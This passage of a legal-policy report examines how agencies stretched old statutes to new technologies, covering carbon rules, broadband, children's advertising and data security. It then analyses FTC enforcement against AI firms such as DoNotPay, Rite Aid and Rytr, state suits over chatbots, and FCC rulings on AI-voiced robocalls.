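The Clean Power Plan of 2015 relied on the phrase "best system of emission reduction", the standard by which the EPA sets limits for existing power plants. The EPA had previously considered only what a plant could do to run more cleanly. In the 2015 plan, it also counted moving production from coal to gas, wind and solar power as part of the best system. It projected that coal's share of the country's electricity would fall from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent by 2030.

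The Supreme Court blocked the EPA's Clean Power Plan in 2016, the first Trump administration repealed it in 2019, and an appeals court threw out the repeal in 2021. In *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), six justices held that Congress had not clearly authorized such a plan. The government had assured them that the EPA would require only as much shifting from coal to cleaner sources as the grid could bear, but the majority took this as a sign of how much the agency was claiming to decide. The plan never took effect, and Justice Kagan noted in dissent that the power industry had beaten the plan's target for cutting emissions without it.

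Doniger (2023) emphasized in *West Virginia, the Inflation Reduction Act, and the Future of Climate Policy* that the EPA kept its power to limit carbon emissions from power plants in traditional ways after *West Virginia v. EPA*. Less than two months after the ruling, Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which calls carbon dioxide an air pollutant in several new funding programs but does not authorize another Clean Power Plan.

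The EPA repealed the 2009 endangerment finding on February 12, 2026, along with every federal greenhouse gas standard for vehicles, according to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). The repeal took effect on April 20. *The Legal Case Against the EPA’s Rescission of the Endangerment Finding* says the EPA dropped its attack on climate science from the final repeal and relied on legal arguments, including a narrower reading of "pollutant" and the major questions doctrine.

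Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within a week. Six months later the court had still not scheduled briefs on the merits, as the climate-skeptic blog Watts Up With That? complained in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026). The 2007 decision gives the challengers a strong argument, and the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) adds that Congress has since built on the EPA's authority in other laws. But the challengers may eventually have to defend the 2007 decision itself. Bloomberg Government's *EPA Endangerment Rollback Primed for Lengthy Legal Road Ahead* notes that three of the four 2007 dissenters are still on the Supreme Court, while all five justices in the majority have left.

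### Internet access

For more than twenty years the FCC could not settle whether companies that sell internet access are more like telephone companies or websites. Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, a "telecommunications service" carries information of the user's choosing without changing it, and its provider is a common carrier that must serve customers on fair terms. An "information service" lets customers store, process or retrieve information, and the FCC has much less power over it. Broadband arguably does both, and its classification determined whether the FCC could impose net neutrality, the rule that providers may not block or slow lawful traffic.

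In 2002 the FCC classified cable broadband as an information service. In 2005, in *Brand X*, the Supreme Court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the agency under *Chevron*. Justice Scalia, dissenting, compared the cable companies to a pizzeria that delivers pizzas but denies that it offers delivery.

The FCC then tried to impose net neutrality without changing the classification. In 2014 the appeals court in Washington struck down most of its rules, because the agency could not treat broadband providers as common carriers after deciding that they were not. The FCC responded in 2015 by reclassifying broadband as a telecommunications service. It undid that change in 2017, under a new president, and restored it in April 2024. All three votes were 3–2 along party lines. The same appeals court upheld the 2015 order in 2016 and most of the 2017 order in 2019, accepting opposite readings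 of the same words because *Chevron* required only that each be reasonable.

The 2024 order came before a different court, the Sixth Circuit, shortly after the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. In August the judges suspended it, saying net neutrality was likely a major question. On January 2, 2025, another panel set the order aside on a simpler ground, holding that broadband providers offer an information service under the best reading of the 1996 definitions. To reclassify broadband again, a future FCC would have to convince judges that this reading was wrong.

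Congress never settled the net neutrality dispute. The Senate voted in 2018 to cancel the 2017 repeal, and the House passed a net neutrality bill in 2019, but neither chamber acted on the other's measure. California wrote its own rules in the meantime, and they survived the federal reversals.

### Television advertising to children

The FTC's proposal to restrict advertising to children never became a final rule. In 1978 its staff argued that it was "unfair" and "deceptive" under Section 5 to advertise on television to children too young to understand that ads are meant to sell them something. The commission asked for comments on banning all advertising aimed at the youngest children and banning ads aimed at somewhat older children for the most sugary foods. The proposal had some legal support. The Supreme Court had said in 1972 that the FTC could judge unfairness by public values beyond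 the antitrust laws, and in 1975 Congress had confirmed the agency's power to make rules about unfair practices.

The plan fared badly politically. Broadcasters, advertisers and food companies lobbied together against it, and the Washington Post's editorial page warned that it would make the FTC "a great national nanny". Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) revives that phrase to oppose a proposed FTC policy on chatbots. Courts dealt only with whether the FTC's chairman had prejudged the matter and never decided whether Section 5 allowed the planned rule.

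In the spring of 1980, Congress briefly let the Federal Trade Commission's funding lapse. It then passed a statute that forbade the FTC to restrict children's advertising by rule on the ground of unfairness, a prohibition that is still law. The statute also suspended the FTC's power to write any advertising rule on that ground. The FTC abandoned its proposed rule on children's advertising in 1981.

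The episode changed Section 5 for everyone else too. In December 1980 the FTC sent Congress a narrower definition of unfairness, centered on harm to consumers. Congress wrote much of it into the statute in 1994. Since then a practice has been unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Congress also added the prevalence requirement for FTC rules. Congress adopted these limits partly because of the dispute over sugary cereal, and the FTC would have to work within them if it wanted to regulate AI by rule.

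### Data security

When companies began losing customers' data to hackers, the FTC again relied on the word "unfair" but did not issue a general rule. It sued one company at a time, usually after a breach, and nearly all settled. By 2014 it had reached more than fifty data security settlements, but no appeals court had ruled on whether Section 5 covered careless security.

Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and took the payment card details of more than 619,000 customers. The FTC sued Wyndham in 2012, alleging, among other things, that one hotel's system used "micros" as both its user name and password. Wyndham replied that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when it is itself the victim of a crime. It also relied on *Brown & Williamson*, noting that Congress had passed narrower laws on financial records and children's data, and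 that the FTC had earlier told Congress it could not require websites to adopt general privacy policies.

In August 2015 the Third Circuit ruled that the case could go ahead. The judges found nothing in the later laws that conflicted with Section 5, and thought the FTC had disclaimed only a broader power than the one it was using. Wyndham had suggested that the FTC would next sue supermarkets for failing to sweep up banana peels. The judges answered that a supermarket that left out enough peels to make 619,000 customers fall should hardly be immune. Wyndham settled that December and agreed to maintain a security program for twenty years.

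LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, had more success against the FTC. One of its employees had installed file-sharing software on a work computer and exposed a file with the personal details of about 9,300 people. The FTC brought an administrative case in 2013 and ordered the company to set up a "reasonably designed" security program. In June 2018 the Eleventh Circuit threw out the order. The judges assumed that LabMD's carelessness was unfair, but held that the order did not require or prohibit anything specific, so no court could fairly punish a violation. The FTC then began writing more detailed orders. LabMD had already stopped testing in 2014, which it blamed partly on the cost of the dispute.

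Congress has never passed a general data security law for businesses or told the FTC to stop using Section 5 to police their data security.

### Which readings survived?

A new problem had to fit the rest of the statute as well as its definition. Nicotine affects the body about as plainly as carbon dioxide is a chemical substance, yet the FDA lost and the petitioners in *Massachusetts* won. Once the EPA called carbon dioxide a pollutant, it had to set standards for cars, which it had done for other pollutants for decades. Once the FDA called a cigarette a device, it had to ban cigarettes. The EPA had a similar problem with permits, where it had to change the statute's own numbers to make its reading workable. An agency that wants to call an AI system a "device" or a "carrier" should first check what other duties come with the label.

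Taking small steps protected agencies in court less than one might expect. The FDA's tobacco rule was mild, since it left adults free to smoke, but the justices judged it by how much power the agency's reading of the statute would give it. They did the same in *West Virginia*, despite the EPA's promise of moderation. Small steps worked better for the FTC on data security, perhaps because each case also rested on a narrow claim that one company had been careless and its customers had lost money.

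The FTC's two campaigns offer the best comparison for judging case-by-case enforcement, because the agency relied on the word "unfair" in the same section both times. The advertising proposal threatened whole industries and united them against the FTC. The data security cases singled out companies that had just suffered an embarrassing breach, and few legislators wanted to defend them. The comparison is imperfect because the FTC narrowed its definition of unfairness between the two campaigns. Case-by-case enforcement also has a drawback. *LabMD* showed that even after more than fifty settlements, a company could reasonably ask what the FTC wanted it to do.

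An agency's reading of an old statute survived most consistently when Congress tolerated it. Congress had built its own scheme for tobacco, and the FDA lost. Congress also rejected the advertising proposal. It left the FTC's data security work alone, and that work continues. But Congress probably tolerates a reading because it is modest or popular, so tolerance may be more a sign that a reading will survive than the reason it does. Tolerance also does not protect a reading from the agency's next leaders. Congress never took away the EPA's authority over greenhouse gases from cars, but the EPA disclaimed that authority in 2026.

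The time each dispute took is easier to measure.

| Dispute | Began | Main question answered | Time unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | FDA proposal, August 1995 | New statute, June 2009 | Almost 14 years |
| Greenhouse gases from cars | Petition to the EPA, October 1999 | *Massachusetts v. EPA*, April 2007 | 7½ years; open again since February 2026 |
| Shifting power away from coal | Clean Power Plan, August 2015 | *West Virginia v. EPA*, June 2022 | Almost 7 years |
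| Broadband | FCC classification, March 2002 | Sixth Circuit ruling, January 2025 | Almost 23 years |
| Children's advertising | FTC proposal, April 1978 | New statute, May 1980 | 2 years |
| Data security | Suit against Wyndham, June 2012 | Third Circuit ruling, August 2015 | 3 years; almost 3 more until *LabMD* on what an order must contain |

Some regulation continued during these years. The ban on selling cigarettes to minors took effect while the rest of the FDA's rule was in court, and the FTC kept reaching settlements. But broadband companies had to plan for rules that might not last past the next election. Even the six years from the Wyndham suit to *LabMD* are longer than ChatGPT has been publicly available, since OpenAI released it in November 2022.

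### How far do these cases predict what will happen with AI?

These five disputes are famous because they were hard. Agencies often apply old statutes to new products without anyone suing, and those cases rarely get into textbooks. An AI regulator therefore cannot use these five to estimate how often it will lose.

The end of *Chevron* also changes how much weight each case deserves. Hickman, Pierce and Walker (2025), in *Federal Administrative Law*, tell law teachers that it "fundamentally alters" how they must teach the subject. The broadband decisions of 2005, 2016 and 2019 depended on deference, so they now offer an agency little support. The FDA lost *Brown & Williamson* even with *Chevron* available, and would presumably do no better today. *Massachusetts* and *Wyndham* are better guides because neither relied on deference. In *Massachusetts* the justices rejected the EPA's reading,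 and in *Wyndham* the judges interpreted Section 5 for themselves because the FTC had sued in court instead of first deciding the case itself.

An AI regulator would have one advantage that the FDA lacked, because Congress has not spent decades passing AI laws on the understanding that a particular agency had no power over the subject. That could change as Congress passes narrower AI laws, and companies would then argue, as Wyndham did, that these had replaced the older, broader statute. *Massachusetts* and *Wyndham* suggest that this argument fails when the agency can obey both laws at once. A law that funded AI safety research would probably not weaken the FTC's case against a deceptive chatbot, but a law that let developers release models on stated conditions might well prevent an agency from adding its own conditions.

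## Which AI harms can consumer protection law reach?

The FTC relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act for its children's advertising proposal and its data security cases, and it now uses the same section against AI companies. The FTC has the easiest case when a company has lied about its AI. It has more to prove when a company has used AI carelessly, and the most to prove when a company has sold a tool that its customers might misuse.

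### What counts as deceptive or unfair

A company deceives consumers if it makes a material claim or omission that is likely to mislead people acting reasonably. A claim is material if it would probably affect what people do or buy, according to the FTC's (2016) summary of its 1983 policy statement on deception. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that a particular customer believed the claim.

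The FTC can find a practice unfair even if it involves no false statement, but under the 1994 test it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A small loss to many people can be substantial. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, risks to health and safety can also qualify, but emotional harm ordinarily does not. Consumers can usually avoid an injury if they know enough to choose something else.

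### False claims about AI products

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's legal documents and advice were as good as a human lawyer's, and had not hired lawyers to check them. All three elements of deception were easy to find, because the slogan was a representation, a reasonable customer might believe it, and anyone deciding whether to pay for a lawyer would care whether it was true.

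DoNotPay settled with the FTC, and all five commissioners approved the final order in January 2025. The order required the company to pay $193,000, tell people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the settlement, and stop advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

Similar cases continued under the second Trump administration. In April 2025 the FTC announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing showed the detector was 53 percent accurate on general-purpose text, little better than chance. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which it accused of falsely claiming to offer an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". The three firms agreed to pay $930,000 in total.

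These cases apply an old statute to conduct it plainly covers, which is probably why commissioners of both parties have supported them. The FTC does not need a view on how AI should work if it can compare what the company promised with what it sold. But this approach protects consumers only from deception. A company that makes modest claims about a bad product is unlikely to fail the deception test unless it hid something its customers needed to know.

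### Careless use of AI

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The software compared shoppers' faces with a database of tens of thousands of images, many of them blurry pictures from security cameras or employees' phones. When it found a match, it alerted employees, often with an instruction to approach the person and ask them to leave.

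The software made thousands of false matches. In five days it sent more than 900 alerts for one person in the database, in over 130 stores across the country, according to the FTC's (2023) federal court complaint. In another case, employees called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her to a picture that they described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair".

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable precautions when using facial recognition, such as testing the software's accuracy, rejecting poor images, training employees and tracking errors. It did not argue that facial recognition is always unfair. Rite Aid's first supplier had disclaimed in its contract any responsibility for false identifications. An internal presentation in favor of expanding the program listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

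The Rite Aid case fits the unfairness test well. Employees followed shoppers, searched them and publicly accused them of theft, so the harm went beyond emotional distress. Shoppers could hardly avoid a system that Rite Aid had told its employees not to reveal. Catching shoplifters is a benefit, but Rite Aid could have kept much of it while testing the software and rejecting poor-quality images.

Rite Aid settled in December 2023. The FTC barred it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. If it later uses biometric surveillance, it must investigate complaints and notify people when it adds them to a database. The commissioners approved the settlement 3-0.

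Section 5 thus applies to a business that uses an AI system, even if another company built it. The FTC's reasoning resembles that in its data security cases, where it also objected to missing precautions. The complaint against Rite Aid shows which precautions the FTC expects from a company that uses AI to make accusations. But Rite Aid settled, so no court decided whether Section 5 requires all of them.

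### Selling a tool that others could misuse

Rytr sold a writing assistant with 43 "use cases", such as emails, product descriptions and story plots. One generated testimonials and reviews. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, a user who entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo" got a glowing review in the voice of an imaginary dog owner, with claims that the dog was shedding less and had a shinier coat.

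Customers on the $29-a-month plan could generate unlimited reviews, and 24 subscribers generated more than 10,000 each. One generated over 83,000 reviews of specific packing and moving services. Another generated more than 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in one month.

Rytr settled in September 2024 without admitting or denying the allegations, according to MediaPost's *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges*. It did not have to pay anything, and it had already stopped offering the feature. The 20-year order banned it from selling any service for generating consumer reviews or testimonials, according to the Federal Register notice (2024). The three Democratic commissioners voted for the settlement, and the two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

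The FTC accused Rytr of deception and unfairness. Rytr had not itself told shoppers anything false, so the deception charge relied on the "means and instrumentalities" doctrine, under which a company violates Section 5 if it gives others the means to deceive people. The doctrine goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a company that sold retailers clothing falsely labeled as wool.

Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, accepted the doctrine but thought it did not cover Rytr. He wrote that the FTC had traditionally used it against products that are deceptive in themselves or have no honest use, and against suppliers of misleading sales material. He argued that the seller of a product with both honest and dishonest uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. Otherwise, he argued, the FTC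 could sue the makers of pencils and printers. The law firm Kelley Drye likewise judged, in *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*, that the case was new because of the FTC's theory of liability, not because it involved AI.

Ferguson's knowledge requirement is sensible, but the case against Rytr might have met it. A company whose records show that one customer generated 83,000 reviews of moving services arguably has reason to know that something is wrong. The majority cited those records but did not allege that Rytr knew, or should have known, how its customers used the reviews.

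### Rytr under the unfairness test

Ferguson's own dissent covered only the deception charge. He joined Holyoak's (2024) *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* on the unfairness charge.

On substantial injury, the majority alleged that Rytr was likely to flood the market with fake reviews, causing shoppers to waste money on disappointing products and honest businesses to lose sales to dishonest ones. Holyoak replied that unfairness "requires proof—not speculation—of harm". She wrote that the complaint did not identify a single Rytr review that anyone had posted, and that it assumed customers published the drafts without correcting them.

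That requires more than the statute does, because Section 5 covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury. Sharma and Rozenshtein say one advantage of agencies is that they can act on a risk before anyone has been injured and could sue. It is also hard to think of an honest reason to generate 83,000 reviews of movers. Still, the FTC had detailed records of what Rytr's customers generated, and one or two published fake reviews would have made its case much stronger.

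The majority argued that consumers could not avoid the injury because Rytr's reviews looked too authentic for shoppers to recognize as fake. Neither dissent contested this. The people at risk were also not Rytr's customers and had probably never heard of the company.

The two sides disagreed most sharply about benefits. The majority alleged that a service generating unlimited false reviews had no legitimate benefits. The consumer group Truth in Advertising (2024) supported the order, pointing out that the tool could produce a detailed review from only a product name, with no information about the user's experience.

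Holyoak thought this misunderstood how a drafting aid works. In her view, the tool saved time for people with honest opinions, and shoppers benefited from reviews those people might not otherwise have written. Even an inaccurate draft could help, because someone who read the dog shampoo draft might remember that their own dog was shedding more and add that to the review.

Holyoak made the stronger argument, mainly because the majority had claimed too much. The majority could have conceded that some customers used the tool honestly and argued that the harm outweighed this benefit. It could also have asked for a narrower remedy, such as a limit on reviews per customer, which would have stopped the subscriber who generated 83,000 reviews without affecting someone who wanted help reviewing one bottle of shampoo.

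### The order's withdrawal

The FTC, by then chaired by Ferguson, canceled the Rytr order on December 22, 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*, 2025). That July, the White House had used its AI Action Plan to tell the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. According to Inside Privacy, the Rytr decision was the FTC's first under the plan.

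According to the FTC, Ferguson and Mark Meador, the only two commissioners left, voted for the cancellation, and Rytr consented. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, they largely adopted the two dissents. They concluded that the complaint had not shown that injury was likely or properly weighed the tool's benefits. Like the dissenters, they did not address whether shoppers could have avoided the injury.

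The law firm Hogan Lovells noted that the FTC had reopened a decision on its own initiative only a handful of times in 25 years, nearly always to modify it (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*). The Rytr order was meant to last 20 years but was set aside after about one. No judge ruled on the legal theory behind the order, so a future commission could try that theory again.

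Holyoak had warned in her dissent that the FTC uses settlements to advance claims that a court would probably reject. The Rytr case supports her concern, since a small company had agreed to drop a product line over a theory that the agency later rejected. But the cancellation did not settle the legal question either, because it was a decision by two commissioners, one of whom had already dissented in the case.

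The FTC can still pursue businesses that buy fake reviews, including AI-generated ones. It banned the practice in a rule issued a few weeks before it announced the Rytr case, and it sent ten companies warning letters about possible violations on the same day it canceled the Rytr order. Under its current leadership, however, it will not pursue a toolmaker like Rytr without evidence of knowledge or harm.

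### Late enforcement and lost refunds

The FTC usually acts after consumers have been harmed. It sued Rite Aid eleven years after the company began using facial recognition and three years after it stopped. The FTC can act sooner if injury is likely, but the dispute over Rytr shows how much evidence some commissioners would want first.

The FTC also has weak financial remedies. Its penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation, but most first violations of Section 5 carry no penalty. Until 2021, the FTC made up for this by asking courts to order refunds under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it seek a "permanent injunction". Federal appeals courts accepted this practice for decades.

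In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) does not authorize courts to order monetary relief such as refunds. A judge had ordered the payday lender in the case to pay $1.27 billion. Justice Breyer reasoned that an injunction stops future conduct and does not compensate for past conduct. Congress had also provided for refunds elsewhere in the statute, under conditions the FTC could avoid if Section 13(b) also allowed them. The FTC had used this power for about forty years, but lost it because the statute's text did not grant it.

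The FTC can still obtain refunds under Section 19, but the process is slower. If the company has not broken an FTC rule, the agency must first win an administrative case and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". It must also sue within three years of the violation. A company that knowingly lied about its AI might meet that standard. A company that merely failed to test its software probably would not, so consumers are least likely to get money back in the cases that are already hardest to prove. Companies can still agree to pay in a settlement, as DoNotPay did, but they have less reason to agree to a large sum that a court could not order.

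Some AI products fall outside the FTC's authority. Section 5 does not cover banks, federal credit unions, common carriers, airlines, most genuine nonprofits, or insurance to the extent that states regulate it. An insurer that uses AI to reject claims would therefore answer mostly to state regulators.

### The click-to-cancel rule

The FTC could avoid some of these limits by issuing a rule on AI, which would let it seek refunds as well as penalties without winning an administrative case first. But it would have to follow the procedure in Section 18, known as Magnuson-Moss rulemaking after the sponsors of the 1975 act that created it. The FTC must publish an advance notice before formally proposing a rule, show that the practice it wants to regulate is prevalent, and offer hearings. It must also analyze the costs and benefits of any rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more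 a year.

The "click-to-cancel" rule shows how damaging a mistake in this procedure can be. The rule would have required companies to make canceling a subscription as easy as signing up. The FTC issued its advance notice in October 2019, formally proposed the rule in March 2023 and received more than 16,000 comments. It first estimated that the rule would cost less than $100 million a year, so it did not publish the preliminary analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives that a more expensive rule requires. The administrative law judge who ran the hearing found that the cost would exceed that amount. The FTC still issued the final rule in October 2024, with only a final analysis.

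On July 8, 2025, almost six years after the FTC began work on the rule, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit threw out all of it, less than a week before its main requirements were due to take effect. The judges held that because the FTC had not issued a preliminary analysis, businesses had lost the chance to challenge its estimates and propose alternatives while the agency could still change its mind. They did not find that the FTC lacked the power to issue the rule, and they said they did not endorse deceptive subscription practices.

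Even a short statute on a specific practice can be more useful to the FTC than years of work on a rule. For subscriptions, the agency could already rely on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which requires online sellers to offer simple ways to stop recurring charges and lets the FTC seek penalties for a first violation. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC charges under the act that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel.

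Magnuson-Moss rulemaking does not always take that long. The FTC proposed a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies in October 2022 and issued it in early 2024. It probably moved quickly because few companies want to defend impersonators. Ferguson's Rytr dissent recounts that the proposal also covered companies that supply the means of impersonation. Many commenters objected that this would make suppliers liable even if they knew nothing about the impersonation. The FTC removed that part and proposed a new version that applied only if the supplier knew, or had reason to know, how the customer would use its product. A rule for makers of AI tools would probably meet the same objection.

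### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots are AI programs that talk with people as a friend, partner or fictional character. By mid-2025 several families had sued chatbot makers, alleging that the chatbots had encouraged children to harm or kill themselves. On September 11, 2025, the FTC used Section 6(b) to order Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to supply information about these products. It asked how the companies test for harm before and after release, restrict children's use, profit from longer conversations and handle what users tell their chatbots.

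The orders did not require the companies to change their products, and such studies can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video streaming companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024.

Other changes came sooner. In October 2025 California passed a law that requires companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Later that month Character Technologies announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The FTC's orders may have influenced the company, but the families' lawsuits and the new state law probably mattered too. In 2026 the FTC opened an investigation into how developers control AI agents, as Zweifel-Keegan reported in *A view from DC*.

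The strength of an FTC unfairness case over a companion chatbot would depend on the injury. Suicide and self-harm are plainly substantial injuries, and a child can hardly be expected to avoid them. A case based on loneliness or dependence would be much harder to make, because the FTC's 1980 policy statement ordinarily excludes emotional harm. The company would also point to the comfort many adults find in its product. A deception case would be simpler if the company had advertised the chatbot as safe for children while knowing it was not.

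### State attorneys general

Every state has a law against deceptive business practices, and most also ban unfair ones. State attorneys general enforce these laws, many of which allow penalties for a first violation and let consumers sue. States can therefore bring the same kinds of AI cases as the FTC and seek stronger remedies, without needing the FTC to agree. Hogan Lovells suggested that state enforcement may become more common as federal priorities change.

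In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, over its use of AI to decide who got a loan. The state alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for discriminatory effects and had given some applicants inaccurate reasons for their rejection. The state relied partly on its general consumer protection statute, which dates from the 1960s.

Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026 under its consumer protection law and other laws. It alleged that the company had presented its chatbots as harmless entertainment even though they had encouraged suicide and self-injury and exposed children to sexual content. The FTC had asked the company for information four months earlier, but Kentucky went straight to court to seek penalties.

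The case may test whether consumer protection law can reach what a chatbot says. Ferguson had already raised free speech objections to the Rytr complaint, arguing that the tool helped people speak. In May 2025, at an early stage of a mother's lawsuit against Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the company's chatbot output as protected speech. If higher courts disagreed, states and the FTC would find it harder to bring cases about chatbot conversations, though they could still sue over false advertising.

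States are also less predictable than a single federal agency, because a company may face different standards in different states and a settlement with one attorney general does not bind the others. The FTC has objected to some state AI laws, warning in a policy statement proposed in July 2026 that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with those laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*.

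## Which AI harms can communications law reach?

The FCC can act against a harmful use of AI only if it involves telephone, radio or television services. Its authority is clearest over robocalls, where it applied the Telephone Consumer Protection Act to AI-generated voices in February 2024. It relied on much vaguer statutory language when it proposed labels for AI content in political advertising later that year.

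### The ruling on artificial voices

For home lines, the TCPA requires consent for calls "using an artificial or prerecorded voice to deliver a message". A separate provision restricts the use of such voices in calls to cellphones, emergency lines and hospital rooms. Congress made an exception for emergencies and let the FCC add exemptions, but it did not define "artificial".

The FCC was already examining AI-generated robocalls before a fake call from President Biden drew wide attention to them. In November 2023 it opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls and wrote that voice cloning seemed to fall within the existing restriction. On January 16, 2024, 26 state attorneys general urged it to treat any AI-generated human voice as artificial. Five days later, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a clone of Biden's voice told them to skip the state's primary and "save" their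 votes for November. The FCC sent a cease-and-desist letter to the company that originated the calls, according to the law firm Cooley (2024). It adopted its ruling on February 2 and released it on February 8.

In its ruling *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the FCC reasoned that cloned voices are artificial because "a person is not speaking them". The FCC had decided in 2020 that the TCPA covers soundboard calls even though a live agent chooses which recorded clips to play, and it applied the same reasoning to AI that talks with the person who answers. A company therefore cannot avoid the TCPA by arguing that its software does the job of a live agent. Nobody who commented on the inquiry opposed these conclusions.

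### Consent rather than a ban

Callers may use AI-generated voices in robocalls if they have consent, although the FCC misleadingly titled its news release "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal". Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC rules voice cloned robocalls are covered by the TCPA* (2024) explained the consent rule in correcting media reports of a ban. A pharmacy, for example, can have an AI voice remind a customer about a prescription if she has agreed to such calls. If the call includes advertising, she must have agreed in writing. The message must also identify who is responsible for the call, and a sales call must offer a way to opt out of future calls.

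Since 1992 the FCC has let campaigns and other noncommercial callers use artificial or prerecorded voices in calls to home landlines without consent, and its *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules Consumer Guide* still includes this rule. The lack of consent therefore mattered only for the New Hampshire calls that reached cellphones.

The consent requirement also applies whether or not the message is true, so a caller who sends an honest AI-voiced message to a voter's cellphone without her consent violates it. If she has consented, the requirement doesn't stop the caller from lying to her in a cloned voice, although laws on fraud or voter intimidation may apply.

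### What the ruling added and left out

People who receive illegal robocalls can sue under the TCPA for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents. Congress created these rights in 1991, and the FCC's later ruling let plaintiffs cite the agency's view that they cover cloned voices. The FCC also had an agreement with 48 attorneys general to work together against robocalls.

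The FCC's ruling that cloned voices are artificial does not help against a swindler who phones someone and lies in his own voice. The case is harder when he speaks through software that makes him sound like the victim's grandson. The victim hears a synthetic voice, but a person is speaking, so the FCC's main reason for the ruling does not clearly apply.

Deepfakes posted online are also outside the TCPA because they are not phone calls. Jessica Rosenworcel, who chaired the FCC, began her statement on the ruling with examples that included two such deepfakes, a fake Tom Hanks selling dental plans and a fake video of Taylor Swift.

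Callers must say who they are, but the ruling did not require them to say that the voice is artificial. The FCC (2024) proposed requiring this in August 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Political Consultants Fight FCC Move to Restrict AI Robocalls* reported that Consumer Reports and AARP supported the proposal, and that AARP argued disclosure would make older people more alert to fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) describes a House bill that would instead require disclosure by statute.

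### Penalties for the New Hampshire call

Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, said he had wanted to warn people about AI. In September 2024 the FCC fined him $6 million. It relied on the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 instead of the TCPA, because Kramer had made the calls appear to come from the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. The 2009 act forbids callers to knowingly display a misleading number or name if they mean to cheat someone, do harm or "wrongfully obtain anything of value".

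The FCC could have brought the same case if Kramer had hired a human impersonator, but it would have needed another law if he had used the cloned voice and displayed his own number.

Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed in August 2024 to pay $1 million. The FCC accused it of breaking caller ID authentication rules, which require phone companies to state how confident they are that a caller may use the number displayed. Lingo had given Kramer's calls the highest rating.

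The League of Women Voters also sued Kramer, including under the TCPA. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression in 2025, but he faced civil damages, according to *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026).

The FCC had already used the TCPA to punish deceptive political calls that involved no AI. In 2020 two conservative activists, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, sent robocalls to tens of thousands of prospective voters in majority-Black areas. The recording falsely warned that people who voted by mail could face arrest and debt collection. The FCC fined the two men about $5.1 million. An AI voice would not have changed the case much, because the TCPA treats artificial and prerecorded voices alike.

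Collecting such fines is difficult. The FCC cannot sue for payment itself, so it must refer cases to the Justice Department, which pursued only two of the nine it received between January 2018 and November 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. Many illegal callers are also overseas. Bringing AI voices under the TCPA did not solve the wider robocall problem. Americans received about 4.2 billion robocalls, legal and illegal, in April 2026.

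### Trial judges can disagree with the FCC

A company sued over an AI-voiced call can ask the trial judge to reject the FCC's interpretation of the law. The Supreme Court allowed this in June 2025 in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a dispute about junk faxes.

McLaughlin, a chiropractic practice, had sued the healthcare company McKesson under the TCPA. While the case was pending, the FCC concluded that the TCPA's ban on junk faxes did not cover faxes that people receive through online services. The trial judge treated this conclusion as binding. Under the Hobbs Act, a 1950 statute, only the appeals courts can "determine the validity" of such FCC orders, and challengers have 60 days to file there.

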